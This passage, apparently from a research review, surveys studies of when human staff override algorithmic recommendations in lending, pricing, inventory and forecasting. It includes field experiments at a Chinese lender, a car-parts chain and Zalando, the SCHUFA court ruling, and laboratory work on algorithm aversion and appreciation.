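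Chen and colleagues estimate that lending was slightly less profitable on the officers' terms than on the AI system's, with an average profit of 13,153 yuan per loan compared with 13,377. As a share of the amount lent, the officers' contribution averaged −0.5%, with a median of almost zero. The officers did better than the AI system on 52% of loans, but a small number of very bad results pulled down their average.

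The profit on the AI system's terms is an estimate, since no loans were made on those terms. If an officer approved a credit line of 200,000 yuan and the system had suggested 100,000, Chen and colleagues assume that the borrower would have drawn and repaid half as much, at the system's interest rate. Some borrowers would surely have turned down a rate of 18% or more, so the estimate may overstate the profit.

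A bigger difficulty with the 61% is that following the AI system would have meant not making those loans, but the main comparison is with the same loans on the system's terms. The comparison therefore cannot show whether approving them was a good idea. They earned less than the loans that both the officer and the system approved, but a company short of customers may still want a less profitable loan. Chen and colleagues also tried assuming that the company would have lent the money to other customers at the previous month's average rate, and their findings about what helped and hurt the officers were largely unchanged.

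Those findings come from comparing loans with different characteristics. In the table, a positive figure means the officer's contribution was higher than on other loans, measured in percentage points of the amount lent.

| Characteristic of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| *Information from people* | | |
| Family would support the borrower | 7.7% | +0.9 |
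| Officer explained a lawsuit | 8.3% | +0.6 |
| Officer wrote long comments | 26.9% | +0.5 |
| Officer noted the firm's place in its supply chain | 2.4% | +0.5 |
| Client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.2 |
| *Conflicting incentives* | | |
| Officer and borrower share a hometown | 5.0% | −1.1 |
| Rate no higher than the sales side proposed | 17.3% | −0.9 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals | 55.1% | −0.7 |
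| Last working hour on Friday | 2.9% | −0.6 |
| *Limits on attention and experience* | | |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38.3% | −1.4 |
| Officer knows little about the industry | 21.6% | −0.7 |
| Half hour before dinner | 8.0% | −0.4 |
| Busiest hours of the day | 25.6% | −0.2 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that officers add value when they use information the AI system lacks, and lose it when they face conflicting incentives or too much complexity. The last group of factors explains the most, at 33% to 38% of the variation their model can account for, against 9% to 10% for information from people. (They give slightly different figures in two places.)

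However, nearly all of that effect comes from borrowers with loans elsewhere, and it may not be about the officers' attention. Such borrowers are probably more likely to default. Because officers usually lent more than the AI system suggested, a default would cost more under the officers' terms, however carefully they had studied the case. Similarly, a borrower with a supportive family may simply be a better risk, so a larger loan earns more. The times of day are a purer test of tiredness, but their effects were small, and the two that measured fatigue disappeared when Chen and colleagues included all the factors together.

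Pay seems to have affected the officers' decisions. At first, officers who approved more loans could expect a larger bonus, and a screen in their meeting room showed everyone's progress. From July 2024, the company gave the default rate on each officer's recent loans the same weight as loan approvals. Afterwards, the officers' own information helped their decisions more, and hometown ties and working on Friday afternoons harmed them less, but complicated cases hurt their results more than before. Other things may also have changed between the two halves of the year, so randomized lending experiments that vary the power to override are better evidence of cause and effect.

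This lender is still the strongest counterexample so far to the idea that people end up approving whatever a model recommends. Its officers had half an hour with each applicant, while the British-based retailer's forecasters had only seconds for each forecast, so the officers could learn things that were unavailable to the AI system. The average officer approved 792 loans in the year, about three per working day. But the company had hired the officers because the system refused too many people, and for the first half of the year it rewarded them mainly for approving loans. The company wanted frequent overrides, so the 61% is better evidence of the officers' freedom to disagree than of their skill at finding the system's mistakes.

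### When a score counts as the decision

A lender in the European Union can get into legal difficulty if it follows credit scores too consistently. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau, calculates scores and supplies them to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan because of a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that it did not make decisions, because the lender chose whether to lend.

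The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument on 7 December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks sometimes refused a consumer loan despite a good score (a high-side override), but almost always refused one when the score was poor, so low-side overrides were rare.

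The Court was also concerned about a gap in the law. If the lender alone had counted as making a decision, the applicant could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA. The lender would have had to give one, but it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Credit scoring remains legal after the judgment, but a bureau whose score counts as a decision must qualify for one of the regulation's exceptions. These cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The Court left the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception, but expressed serious doubts that it did.

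The lender had formal authority over the loan, but the Court considered what usually happened after a poor score, which is close to asking who had real authority. The judgment gives no percentage for "draws strongly", and it leaves open whether the phrase covers officers who examine every low-scoring applicant carefully and nearly always agree with the score. If a lender discouraged low-side overrides, as American examiners did for years, an applicant in Europe could more easily argue that the score had determined the decision.

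## Field experiments that gave or removed the power to override

Company records rarely show what would have happened without an override, and even the study of the Chinese lender had to estimate it. A company can find out by randomly choosing which overrides take effect. A few retailers and lenders have run similar experiments. Overrides lost money in some and made money in others.

### Why chance helps

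Suppose a buyer overrides a model on 200 products, which then earn an average of $40 each, while the other products earn $60. Buyers tend to step in when a product is already in trouble, so the overrides may not have caused the whole $20 difference. Suppose instead that the company carries out a random 100 of the 200 overrides and follows the model on the other 100. If the first group earns $40 per product and the second earns $45, the overrides cost about $5 each. The buyer chose all 200 products for the same sorts of reasons, so those reasons cannot explain the $5 difference.

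effect of overrides = average result where the company carried them out − average result where it blocked them

Adjusting the records for differences between products is easier than running an experiment but may not work. Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024), in *Observational price variation in scanner data cannot reproduce experimental price elasticities*, used 389,890 random prices from a grocery chain in the American Midwest, covering 409 products at 82 stores over 35 weeks. They concluded that the price changes in ordinary supermarket records were not enough to work out how customers respond to prices. Without knowing that, nobody can calculate what an overridden price would have earned.

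Some studies called field experiments also rely on adjustment. Revilla and colleagues, who found that planners helped most with long-range forecasts, compared products with different amounts of human involvement, matching them on turnover, price, market segment and category. Products matched on those four measures may still differ in other ways that affect the forecast.

### Vetoes at a car-parts retailer

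*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) provides the clearest test of a veto. The experiment took place at a chain that sells replacement car parts. A car contains about 30,000 parts, most of which fit only one model. Stock in this business turns over about once a year, and customers with a broken car will go elsewhere rather than wait for a part. The chain had a tool that used local car registrations, the weather and past sales to forecast demand for each part in each store, and recommended removing weak products. According to an account from Kushwaha's employer, George Mason University (*In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, 2021), the chain's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations and kept the parts on the shelf.

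Whether to keep a slow seller is a narrow calculation:

keep the part if expected yearly sales × profit per sale > yearly cost of holding it

Suppose a part costs the store $100, sells for $160, and costs a quarter of its purchase price, or $25, to hold for a year. The store should keep it if it expects more than 25 ÷ 60, or about 0.42, sales a year. That means keeping a part that sells once every two years but not one that sells once every three, a difference a buyer would have trouble judging from memory.

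For each product, the company followed the tool's recommendations in a randomly chosen 15% or so of the stores and the buyers' decisions in the rest. The trial ran for 12 months and involved more than 30,000 products. The buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it by more than 23% for products at the growth stage, meaning those new to the market. The overall effect was negative because most car parts are at the mature or declining stage, where overrides reduced profitability.

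The researchers' explanation is that buyers have private information about new parts, for which the tool has no sales history. While a car is under warranty, dealers handle its repairs and order parts from the original manufacturers, so those manufacturers learn early which parts are selling. The same manufacturers supply the retailer, and the researchers learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers talk about this all the time. The interviews make the explanation plausible, but buyers were not randomly assigned well-informed suppliers.

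The trial tested only overrides that kept a part the tool would have removed. It did not test whether the same buyers were good at spotting parts that the tool wrongly kept.

### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a second experiment at a spare-parts chain, with the opposite result. Merchants could change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to set stock levels, rather than vote on the algorithm's decisions as before. Letting them adjust the forecasts raised profitability by 4.92% on average, compared with products managed by the algorithm alone.

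The experiment covered 17,476 products, 96 suppliers and 24 merchants. The merchants were not sparing with their changes. They altered about 80% of the forecasts for established products, typically by 13% to 17%. Nearly all the benefit came from a small part of the range, as Kesavan and colleagues show by sorting the products into tenths according to the gross margin each had earned in the previous year:

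| Products, ranked by gross margin | Share of all gross margin | Share of the net gain from merchants' changes |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 61.7% | 66% |
| Second tenth | 21.0% | 31% |
| Third tenth | 8.5% | 10% |
| Next three tenths | 6.2% | 2% (no clear effect) |
| Next three tenths | 2.5% | −10% |
| Bottom tenth | 0.2% | 1% (no clear effect) |

If the merchants had adjusted only the top 30% of products, the company would have gained about 7% more than it did. This is partly because the same improvement is worth more on a product that earns more. But the merchants also seem to have made better adjustments where more money was at stake. On the higher-margin half of the products, their changes cut the average squared forecast error from 2.55 to 1.81. On the other half, the error rose from 2.18 to 2.69, although that rise could be due to chance.

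The study also gives a neat account of when an adjustment helps. Define the algorithm's error as its forecast minus actual demand. Then:

change in error variance = variance of the merchants' changes + 2 × covariance of the algorithm's error and the merchants' change

Covariance measures how far two quantities move together. Useful changes lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low, so their covariance with the error is negative. Random changes add the first term, and the second does nothing to offset it. In this experiment the first term was about 2,361 and the second about −4,130, for a net reduction of roughly 1,770. The merchants had some idea which forecasts were wrong and in which direction. They were not just correcting a general tendency to forecast too high or too low, because they hardly moved the average forecast. By the same formula, people with real information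 can still make forecasts worse, as Organon's managers did, if the noise in their changes adds more error than the information removes.

In this experiment, merchants raised profits on the high-margin half of established products. Across all established products, however, they made almost no difference to the average squared error, which was 2.26 without them and 2.25 with them. Their changes improved accuracy on valuable parts and reduced it on cheap ones, and these effects cancelled out in the average error but not in profit. Many of the forecasting records discussed earlier count every product equally, so they may undervalue planners who concentrate on the products that matter.

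Overrides lost money in the first experiment but made money in the second. Some of the difference must arise because the first experiment looked only at products the tool had already flagged for removal, while the second covered a wider range. New products explain little of it. Merchants again did well on them, but only 521 of the 17,476 products were at the growth stage, and there were also gains on valuable established products.

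The most plausible remaining reason is the division of labour. In the first experiment, a buyer who had heard that a part would soon sell better also had to decide whether the extra sales justified the cost of holding it in each store. In the second, the merchant supplied the news about demand and the algorithm weighed the costs. This is a conjecture, since neither trial compared merchants who had a veto with merchants who could adjust a forecast. It also does not justify letting people change a model's inputs in general. Loan officers at the large European bank changed inputs to get loans approved, whereas the car-parts merchants had little obvious reason to want a wrong forecast.

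### How Zalando approves a price

The next two experiments took place at Zalando, where the algorithm's price takes effect unless someone overrides it. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes how the prices are set. Each week a forecasting model predicts demand for every product in every country at 15 possible discount levels. An optimization program then picks the discounts, between 0% and 70%, that should earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target. The program works within safety limits, such as a maximum week-to-week price change.

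Category managers know fashion and each look after one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear. After the algorithm sets its discounts, they pick out products they think they can price better and propose a discount for each. They can only lower a price, and they must propose the same discount in every country, although the algorithm sets a different one for each. Pricing managers then approve or reject the proposals for their own country in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check only that the overall level of discount suits the country's targets, not the individual prices.

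In the period studied, category managers changed about 7% of daily prices. Sales at those prices brought in about 15% of revenue and 7% of profit. A product whose price they changed therefore brought in about twice as much revenue as the average product, but no more profit.

Two people formally approve each of these prices, but only the category manager has formed a view of the product, so the second approver did not add a second opinion about the price. The pricing manager has real authority over the country's average discount and, at most, formal authority over the price of a particular pair of boots.

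### Blocking the changes at Zalando

Zalando began cautiously, with the price changes it expected to be worst. For every change a manager proposed, the company's software predicted the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's. The researchers ranked the proposals by the difference and took the bottom half, which covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. They grouped similar products into clusters and randomized by cluster, so that customers were less likely to switch between close substitutes in the treatment and control groups. Zalando blocked the managers' discounts in half the clusters for 15 days. The managers did not know about the experiment and worked as usual.

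The second experiment dropped the restriction. It ran for 13 days in eight countries, covered about 650,000 products, and blocked every discount that category managers proposed for the treated group. Managers had changed the price in about 7% of cases, so Huelden and colleagues report results both for those products and for the whole range. In both experiments, they compared the change in the treated group with the change in the control group over the same days.

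| Effect of blocking managers' discounts | First experiment: worst-rated half | Second experiment: products with a discount from managers | Second experiment: whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% | −0.3% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% | −5.5% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% | −3.7% (could be chance) |
| Profit | +237% | −12.7% (could be chance) | −3.6% (could be chance) |

The 237% looks so large because it is a percentage of what these products would have earned at the managers' prices, which was very little. One half of them would have made a loss. Still, blocking the discounts that the software rated worst was clearly profitable over those two weeks.

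When Zalando blocked all discounts, revenue from the affected products fell by more than a third and profit did not rise. The experiment gave Zalando no good reason to expect a gain from blocking the managers' discounts. It does not show that the managers made no difference to profit, because the estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about 29% to a rise of about 4%.

That average combined two quite different effects. When Huelden and colleagues split the affected products by the same rating, blocking the better half of the discounts cut profit by 32%. Blocking the worse half raised profit by about 10%, though that increase could be due to chance. A company could use the rating to decide which overrides to allow.

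One likely problem with the bad discounts is that managers made them too uniform across countries. Blocking the managers' overrides made prices vary more between countries, and a discount that suits Germany may be unnecessary in Spain. Huelden and colleagues think the good discounts came when safety limits had kept the algorithm from discounting more deeply, and that managers then took a risk the company did not allow the software to take alone.

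Two weeks is a short time to judge a discount. If an autumn coat does not sell at the higher price, it stays in the warehouse, and Zalando may have to sell it later for even less. Clearing such stock was one of the managers' reasons for intervening. Sales fell by 65% in the first experiment, so some of the profit gain may have reduced profit later in the season. Prices across the whole range also fell slightly. The researchers believe the algorithm lowered other prices to compensate when higher prices on the blocked products threatened the overall balance. If so, the trial measured the combined effect of blocking managers and the algorithm's response.

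The rating has a weakness as a filter on human oversight, because it comes from the company's own forecasts. Suppose the demand model predicts that a coat nobody wants will sell well at full price. A manager who sees the error and cuts the price will receive a poor rating, because the model predicts a worse margin at the lower price. The filter would then block the correction. It is good at catching managers' ordinary mistakes, but may work worst when the model is badly wrong. Zalando has kept people involved. *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans* (Gouttes, 2024), a talk on the company's pricing, listed human interactions as the first of two challenges for a tool that recommends discounts on about 900,000 articles in 25 countries.

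### Giving lenders a slider

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment that gave people more power to override, whereas the retailers took that power away. It studied 428 firms that sell to other businesses on credit. Each firm decides how much a customer may owe at any one time, and the average firm had more than 7,000 such customers. All of the firms subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network scores each customer from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit line.

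Before the experiment, lenders saw the recommended line as a single fixed number, and many lenders' employers limited how far they could depart from it. On 30 November 2018, a random half of the lenders received a slider. It started at the recommended line, and they could drag it toward "conservative" or "aggressive" if they had their own information about the customer. An email, an online seminar and a banner encouraged them to use it. No lender knew that this was an experiment.

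Among lenders with the slider, the gap between what they lent and what the model recommended grew by 18% more than in the control group. They moved credit from some customers to others, with a few large increases and many smaller cuts, but did not lend more in total.

Over the next three months, these lenders' portfolios improved more than the control group's, in how promptly customers paid and in their credit scores. All of the improvement came from private companies with no public accounts and no social media presence. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones with social media accounts. A supplier who deals with a small firm every week can learn things about it that aren't online, but that advantage seems to disappear once the model has enough information about the firm.

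Lenders with the slider did worse on credit risk when they were competing with other suppliers for the customer, but they later won larger orders from those customers. The model predicted late payment and did not account for future business. Measured by its objective, these overrides were mistakes, though a sales director might have approved of them.

The control group could also depart from the recommendations to some extent, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. Three months is again a short period for judging credit. One of the two measures of success, the later credit score, comes from Credit2B's own model, so the payment record is better evidence.

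### Replacing the underwriter

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studies a large American car-loan company that in 2013 began using an automated system that could do an underwriter's whole job. Car dealers sent the company their customers' loan applications, and the company had to decide which loans to bid for against other lenders, and on what terms. It randomly assigned each application to the system or to one of its human underwriters. About two million applications led to some 140,000 loans.

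Loans from human underwriters earned a profit of 26.4%. Loans from the machine earned 2.7 percentage points more, a relative increase of 10.2%. The machine's loans also had a default rate 1.6 percentage points lower, a relative decrease of 6.8%, even though they carried interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher.

Jansen and colleagues trace the gap to incentives and to the difficulty of the loans. The company required an exception and a higher interest rate for loans to risky borrowers above 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters favoured risky borrowers just below that threshold, where they could still make a competitive bid and win the loan. Among loans just below the threshold, those from the machine were 8 percentage points less likely to have defaulted after three years. People did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but fell behind as loans became harder to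 predict.

Companies often plan to automate the easy cases and send the hard ones to people, but this experiment suggests that the plan can be backwards. A case that is hard for a model is a good candidate for human judgement only if the person knows something more about it. This may be why the result differs from that of the slider study, in which people helped most with the borrowers the model had the least information about. The suppliers in that study traded with their borrowers, whereas an underwriter at the car-loan company was assessing a stranger through an application sent by a dealer.

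None of the 140,000 loans involved an override in the sense used here, because the human underwriters were not responding to the machine's recommendation. The experiment shows what the company gained by replacing one process with another. An underwriter who saw the machine's proposed terms and changed only a few of them might have done better than either process.

### Showing loan officers the model's reasons

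*The Power of Disagreement*, an experiment in which people reviewed an algorithm's loan recommendations, comes closest to testing that arrangement. Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explains the design in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. The researchers varied whether officers could see the main factors behind each recommendation, although the university presents the study as one that encouraged officers to question the algorithm.

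The algorithm was highly accurate, so following it was usually right. Officers who saw the factors did not disagree with it much more often than the others, but they were quicker to notice when the factors did not fit together or did not fit the applicant, and their overrides in those cases tended to improve the decision. The gain came mainly from lending to good borrowers whom the algorithm would have refused, and bad loans did not rise significantly. Decisions got worse when officers disagreed very often.

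The explanations appear to have raised the catch rate while leaving the override rate almost unchanged, so a bank that monitored only the override rate would have seen almost no effect. Unfortunately, Lu's account gives no figures, though this is the only one of these experiments that directly tested whether people can find a model's mistakes. A careful reader can spot a contradiction in the model's reasons, but explanations may not reveal a mistake when the reasons look consistent.

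### Which overrides were worth making

The override rate is a poor guide to whether overrides add value. The car-parts buyers rejected more than half of the tool's recommendations and lost money, while the merchants in the later experiment changed about 80% of forecasts and made money. Zalando's managers changed 7% of prices, and the average effect on profit was too uncertain to tell whether it was positive or negative.

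Private information is a better guide to when people add value. They added value on new car parts, on small firms with no public profile, and probably on some fashion trends, but lost it on old parts with long sales histories and on car loans to strangers. Still, people with private information do not always do better than a model that lacks it. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023), in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, built a model of each salesperson at an aluminium retailer from that person's past prices, much as Bowman had done with production managers. In a field experiment, they showed salespeople the price their own model would have set. Profits rose, although the models lacked what the salespeople knew about the current deal. The gain in consistency evidently outweighed the loss of that information.

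The stakes also matter, but most of the evidence comes from the second car-parts experiment, where merchants helped mainly on the most profitable products.

Allowing overrides selectively is harder, because a company needs a rule it can apply before it knows which overrides will be right. The experiments suggest a few such rules. A company could reserve overrides for products with little sales history or high margins, or allow them where the model's stated reasons conflict. It could also use Zalando's rating, despite the weakness already mentioned. Nobody has yet tested most of these rules on new decisions. The researchers found the patterns behind them by splitting up the results of experiments designed to answer a broader question, and patterns found that way are often weaker when applied to new cases.

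These experiments all concern routine decisions. For human oversight of AI, it often matters more whether a person would stop a rare, serious failure, and experiments that measure average profit can mislead on this. Suppose overrides make a retailer's routine prices slightly worse, at a cost of $1 million a year. Suppose also that the pricing model fails once every five years on average, that each failure costs $20 million, and that managers would stop half of these failures. Stopping them would save an average of $2 million a year, which is more than the overrides cost, so the managers' power to override is worth keeping. But a 13-day trial has less than a 1% chance of including a failure, and without one, it would show that the company could save money by blocking overrides. Even a 12-month trial would include no failure about four times out of five.

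If the managers would stop only one failure in ten, they would save $400,000 a year, and the company should block overrides after all. The right policy depends on what share of these failures managers would stop, and the trial almost certainly included no such failures. A company could estimate that share by planting serious errors in the recommendations and counting how many its managers stopped, but none of these experiments did so.

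Zalando's approval process suggests what such a test might find. If a fault discounted everything by 70%, the pricing managers would probably notice, because they watch the average discount in their country. If it made half the products far too cheap and the other half far too expensive, the average might hardly move. The category managers could lower any prices they noticed were too high, but they had no power to raise those that were too low.

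## Laboratory experiments on following and rejecting model advice

Companies rarely know how many of a model's serious errors their managers would stop, and few would plant errors in real prices or loans to find out. In a laboratory, researchers know the right answers and can set the model's accuracy. The two best-known findings from laboratory experiments seem to contradict each other. In one set of experiments, people became less willing to use a model after seeing it make mistakes, even though it forecast better than they did. In another, people gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm than to the same advice labelled as coming from other people.

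### Turning away from a model that errs

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the first, participants played business school admissions officers. They used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how each applicant had ranked among classmates. A statistical model also predicted each applicant's rank from these details. Some participants began by making 15 practice forecasts and seeing how far off they were, some saw how the model did on 15 applicants, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten applicants.

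People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in this task, and 90% to 97% larger in another, which involved ranking American states by number of airline passengers. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of practice forecasts, 83% saw the model's forecasts do better. Yet in all four experiments that made the comparison, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Their confidence in the model fell, but seeing their own larger errors did little to reduce their confidence in their own forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion.

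Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. In the largest experiment, people who had seen no results expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6 right. They also overestimated themselves, expecting to get 17 right and getting 2. Among participants who thought the model was closer to perfect than they were, 55% of those who had seen its results still bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

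Participants who chose to use their own forecasts in effect overrode all ten of the model's forecasts before seeing any of them, much like the early managers who ignored whatever the analysts sent them.

### Weight on advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used a different design. Participants made an estimate, saw some advice and could then revise their answer. The measure of influence is:

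weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, reads advice of 163 pounds and settles on 152. The person has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so the weight on advice is 0.45. A value of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the person adopted it completely.

In each of the following tasks, all participants received an average of other people's estimates as advice. Only the label on the advice differed, and both labels were accurate.

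| Task | Weight when labelled as an algorithm's | Weight when labelled as other people's |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| A song's position in the charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How someone would rate a possible date | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues call this algorithm appreciation. They asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment, and on average the researchers wrongly expected people to prefer human advice.

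However, a weight of 0.45 means that even participants who showed "appreciation" for the algorithm often overrode it. If everyone moved part of the way toward the recommendation, every final answer differed from it and the override rate was 100%. If instead some people adopted the advice and the rest ignored it, at most 45% adopted it. The override rate was therefore at least 55%, not counting anyone whose first guess happened to match the advice. In a further experiment, the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's estimates and the human advice came from one person. Logg and colleagues argue that the best weights would have been 1 for the algorithm and 0.5 for the person, but participants gave them 0.34 and 0.24.

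Seventy professionals who worked in American national security gave advice even less weight. They discounted it heavily whether it came from an algorithm or from people, and when it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary online participants. The accuracy result rests on only three forecasts, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong. But managers probably resemble these professionals more than they resemble the online participants.

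### Why both results can hold

The most important difference between Logg and colleagues' experiments and the aversion experiments is probably whether participants had experienced the model's errors. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. In the aversion experiments, people who had not seen the model's results either preferred the model or were roughly indifferent, so the two sets of findings agree where the conditions match.

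People's attachment to their own judgement also makes them less likely to choose a model. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without any practice forecasts, 88% of participants chose the model's forecasts over another participant's, but only 66% chose them over their own. In the last of the aversion experiments, however, seeing the model's results still made participants less likely to choose it over a stranger's forecasts, so attachment to their own judgement cannot be the whole explanation.

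The two designs also measure the same behaviour differently. Someone who would like to move a third of the way toward the model's forecast counts as taking advice if the design allows partial movement. If the same person has to choose one source for all ten forecasts, they may well choose their own and appear to reject the model entirely.

If seeing a model's errors makes people more likely to override it, override rates should depend partly on whether people can see how accurate its recommendations were. Demand planners find out every month, if their software shows them. A loan officer who follows a recommendation to refuse an applicant never learns whether it was wrong. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they do not see. That may help a company that wants its staff to use a good model, but staff could also keep trusting a bad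 one.

### Permission to make a small change

Aversion weakens considerably when people can alter the model's answer. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how 20 high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test. They told everyone that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Three groups chose between the model and their own forecasts, on different terms:

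| If they chose the model, participants could | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| change nothing | 32% |
| change ten of the 20 forecasts by any amount | 73% |
| change every forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |

Participants who could change every forecast by up to 10 percentiles changed them by 4.7 on average. In a later experiment, the size of the change allowed made no difference to how many people chose the model. Having some control over the forecasts also made people more satisfied with the process and more tolerant of the model's errors.

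This suggests that much of the appeal was symbolic, since people valued having a say without much regard to how much they could change. Even a 5-point change can improve a forecast, but such limited control could not prevent a large error. If the model puts a student at the 70th percentile and the participant is sure that the 30th is closer to the truth, the participant can lower the forecast only to the 60th.

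Limiting how far participants could change the model's forecasts did little harm in this task, because they had the same information as the model and so had little basis for a large change. In a further experiment, participants with limited freedom did better in the long run than those with unlimited freedom. Company planners' larger changes, by contrast, were probably better informed than their smaller ones. A cap would allow the small changes planners made to feel that a forecast was their own, but block the large ones they made because a customer had just cancelled. A company could use a cap to win acceptance for a good model, but it should not then count the staff's approval as protection against a serious failure.

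### A queue of customers waiting for jokes

Company records suggest that people override less when they have more decisions to make, but workload and model quality both differed from company to company. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2025) varied workload and model quality separately in *Algorithm Reliance*. The University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* reports roughly 400 participants.

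Snyder and colleagues asked participants to recommend jokes to simulated customers. Participants saw how each customer had rated four jokes, then picked one of eight others. An algorithm with the same four ratings offered its own choice. Participants earned more if the customer liked the joke and had not waited long. In the busier setting, a new customer arrived every eight seconds on average, over five rounds of five minutes.

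People used the algorithm's advice more when the algorithm was better and when the queue was busier. Participants with the inferior algorithm made slightly worse recommendations than people with no algorithm, so they did not screen out all of its poor advice.

Participants' decision times help distinguish thoughtful adherence from ratification. Participants served customers faster with an algorithm than without one only when the algorithm was good and the queue was busy. In the other conditions, people who took the algorithm's advice still spent time deciding whether to take it, although they would have earned more by hurrying. In the busy condition with the good algorithm, participants worked especially fast in the later rounds and increasingly defaulted to its choice, which looks much more like ratification.

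This reliance may not have been careless, however. In *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), an earlier version of the study, Snyder and colleagues attribute the growing effect of workload to learning. People with more customers get more feedback about the algorithm, so they find out sooner that it is good. A planner with 6,500 forecasts a week could also get plenty of feedback, but has little time to look at it.

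The software also made it easy to accept the algorithm's suggestion, because the click that revealed the suggestion also selected it. At Zara, where an override could save work later, managers of the company's own stores overrode more often when they had more prices to set. People under pressure seem to choose whichever option is less work, which is usually accepting the recommendation.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

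A good model can reduce effort even without a queue. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that a more accurate AI can therefore lead to worse decisions. Suppose a recruiter finds a case worth checking only if the AI has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the AI is wrong 15% of the time on every kind of case, the recruiter checks everything and, if the checks are perfect, makes no mistakes. If the AI is wrong only 5% of the time on every kind of case, the recruiter checks nothing, and 5% of the decisions are wrong.

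To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters for an hour each, at their usual rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how well each person had done in mathematics. He randomly assigned each recruiter to receive no AI advice, advice that was about 75% accurate, advice that was about 85% accurate, or perfect advice, and the recruiters knew which group they were in. They received feedback on the first 12 applications, which were for practice, but not on the other 32.

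Recruiters with the 85% system followed its advice more often than those with the 75% system and spent less time on each application. In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), Jason Collins worked out the accuracy of their decisions from the published regressions:

| AI advice | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 72.3% |
| Weaker system | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better system | 85% | 74.4% |

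The one-point difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. Dell'Acqua found a clearer difference on a ten-point measure that also took account of how confident recruiters were.

The gap between the better system and the recruiters using it was larger. The system's advice was right 85% of the time, but the recruiters' decisions were right only 74.4% of the time. They must therefore have overridden at least 11% of all recommendations, including at least one in eight of the correct ones. They looked less carefully but kept overriding the system, and did so badly, so "asleep" doesn't quite describe them. Collins concludes that the company would do better to remove recruiters from a simple prediction task like this one.

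The theory assumed that effort leads to the right answer, but recruiters working without AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They had only a short application and could not phone the applicant or ask a former employer. Extra effort should help more where people can gather more information, as the Chinese lender's officers could in a 30-minute interview.

More experienced recruiters accounted for much of the pattern. They were more inclined to rely on their own judgment, so they did better than less experienced recruiters with the weaker model and worse with the perfect one. They had trouble adjusting this reliance even when they knew how accurate the model was.

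Collins also doubts that the 75% and 85% figures caused the difference. The instructions described the better system as performing "very well" and the weaker one as performing "well", and they differed in other wording too, so people may have reacted to the wording. He thinks the findings on time and effort are more likely to hold up than the one on accuracy. In the loan-officer experiment, officers who saw the main factors behind a highly accurate model's recommendations became better at choosing which ones to override, so high accuracy does not always make people inattentive in a harmful way.

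### A supervisor above the planner

A company might add a second reviewer if the first is unreliable. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025), in *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting*, studied an arrangement in which an AI system forecasts demand, a planner accepts or revises the forecast, and a supervisor chooses between the AI's figure and the planner's.

In the first of two experiments, supervisors learned how often planners' revisions improved the forecast overall. If 40% of revisions improve the forecast and nothing else distinguishes one revision from another, a supervisor should always keep the AI's forecast, which will be the right choice 60% of the time. Approving 40% of the revisions at random would be right only 52% of the time. The supervisors were overoptimistic and drawn toward the average, rather than simply following the odds.

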